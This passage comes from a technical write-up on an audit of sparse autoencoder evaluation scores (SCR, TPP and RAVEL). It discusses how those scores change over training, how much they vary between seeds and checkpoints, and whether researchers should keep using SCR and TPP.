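TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were ablated. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at N = 10. The steepest of those declines, 0.065 per billion tokens, adds up to about 0.09 over the rest of the run, three times the smallest trustworthy difference. TPP's declines at N = 50 add up to between 0.03 and 0.07. Differences of that size between two single runs would not be convincing, but each slope uses about two dozen checkpoints, and all four slopes are negative.

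The slopes start at 100 million tokens, after the early rise that Karvonen and colleagues saw in many scores, so Chanin goes too far in concluding that the falling scores imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The early rise and later decline are compatible with each other and with the 2024 paper on TPP, in which scores rose over 200 million tokens of training.

A falling score indicates a fault in the test only if the SAE was improving. Longer training lowers the reconstruction error but doesn't guarantee better-separated concepts. If training increased feature splitting, for example, a lower SCR score at N = 10 would be correct. Two of the audit's results make this less likely to explain falling scores in general. RAVEL's Disentangle score, which also measures separation, rose throughout training for all four SAEs. And splitting should lower scores most when the experimenter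 ablates few latents, but TPP scores rose with small sets and fell with large ones.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually want to know whether one way of training an SAE is better than another. Noise in the test makes this hard to judge, and so does the fact that the same method produces a different SAE each time. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, three times each, and took nine checkpoints from each run. The table divides the variation in each score among the three sources.

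| Score | Version of the SAE | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| RAVEL Cause | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| TPP, N = 20 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share due to the version exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Among the editing tests' scores, only RAVEL's Disentangle score exceeded 20%. Even so, its rankings of the four versions agreed only weakly between training seeds, with an average correlation of 0.20. With SCR at N = 10 and TPP at N = 10 or 20, a different version scored best on each of the three seeds. This would happen 38% of the time if the best version were random, so it adds little evidence that the scores are unreliable.

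SCR and TPP fail here for different reasons. TPP scores varied mostly between checkpoints of the same run. SCR scores at N = 20 were fairly steady within a run but changed when Chanin retrained the same version with another seed. SCR may well measure a lasting property of an individual SAE but be of little use for judging the method that produced it.

RAVEL's threshold of 0.004 therefore applies to comparing two particular SAEs. Showing that one training method beats another requires several SAEs from each method and a larger difference in scores. It is also possible that the four versions separate concepts equally well, in which case no test of that ability should have found a difference.

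### Whether to stop using SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends that researchers avoid both tests. The case against TPP is strong, because no setting passed all three checks. With 10 or 20 latents ablated, the score on Gemma is mostly noise, and on the artificial data the score with 10 ablated had no relation to the quality of the directions. With 50 or more, the score falls as training goes on.

The evidence on SCR is more mixed and depends heavily on $N$. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results and reported that designs kept the same relative positions from 5 to 50 but not at 500. They had therefore already warned about the setting that produced the reversed ranking, 500. The negative correlation at 50 casts more doubt on SCR because it falls within the range they considered safe.

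At 20 or below, SCR separated the four SAEs of the long training run well. The spread between them was 3.5 to 3.9 times the variation between checkpoints, compared with 2.6 times for RAVEL's Disentangle score. SCR's most prominent ranking, which favoured Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, also has some independent support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the artificial features best by both MCC and F1, despite reconstructing poorly. This agreement is less persuasive because the artificial features were arranged in hierarchies, which suit a design with nested dictionaries.

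SCR scores for BatchTopK SAEs still fell during training, at both $N = 10$ and $N = 20$, though nobody has shown that those SAEs were getting worse. A large, consistent gap in SCR between designs is some evidence that one is better if it is measured at several L0 values with more than one SAE for each, but a gap of a few hundredths between two variants is too small to count as evidence.

The audit's training results come only from Gemma-2-2B, with one seed for each of the four long runs and three for each Matryoshka version. Its artificial data involves no language model and assumes that every feature is a fixed direction, which may be false for some concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap, so they can't say how realistic their settings are. Their data can show that a test fails under favourable conditions,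 but a test that does well on it could still fail on a real model.

SCR and TPP can help to show that an SAE is badly broken, even where they can't rank the ones that work. The recommendation is therefore consistent with the fact that SCR, and less clearly TPP, exposed the SAE with a shuffled decoder. Shuffling lowered SCR by several times the smallest trustworthy difference, whereas competing versions of a working SAE may differ by less than the noise. The artificial data shows a similar contrast for TPP at N = 10. Its correlation with MCC was between 0.65 and 0.77 on the three altered versions of the data, when the comparison included the perfect SAE and three broken ones, but −0.03 among the 35 trained SAEs on the original data.
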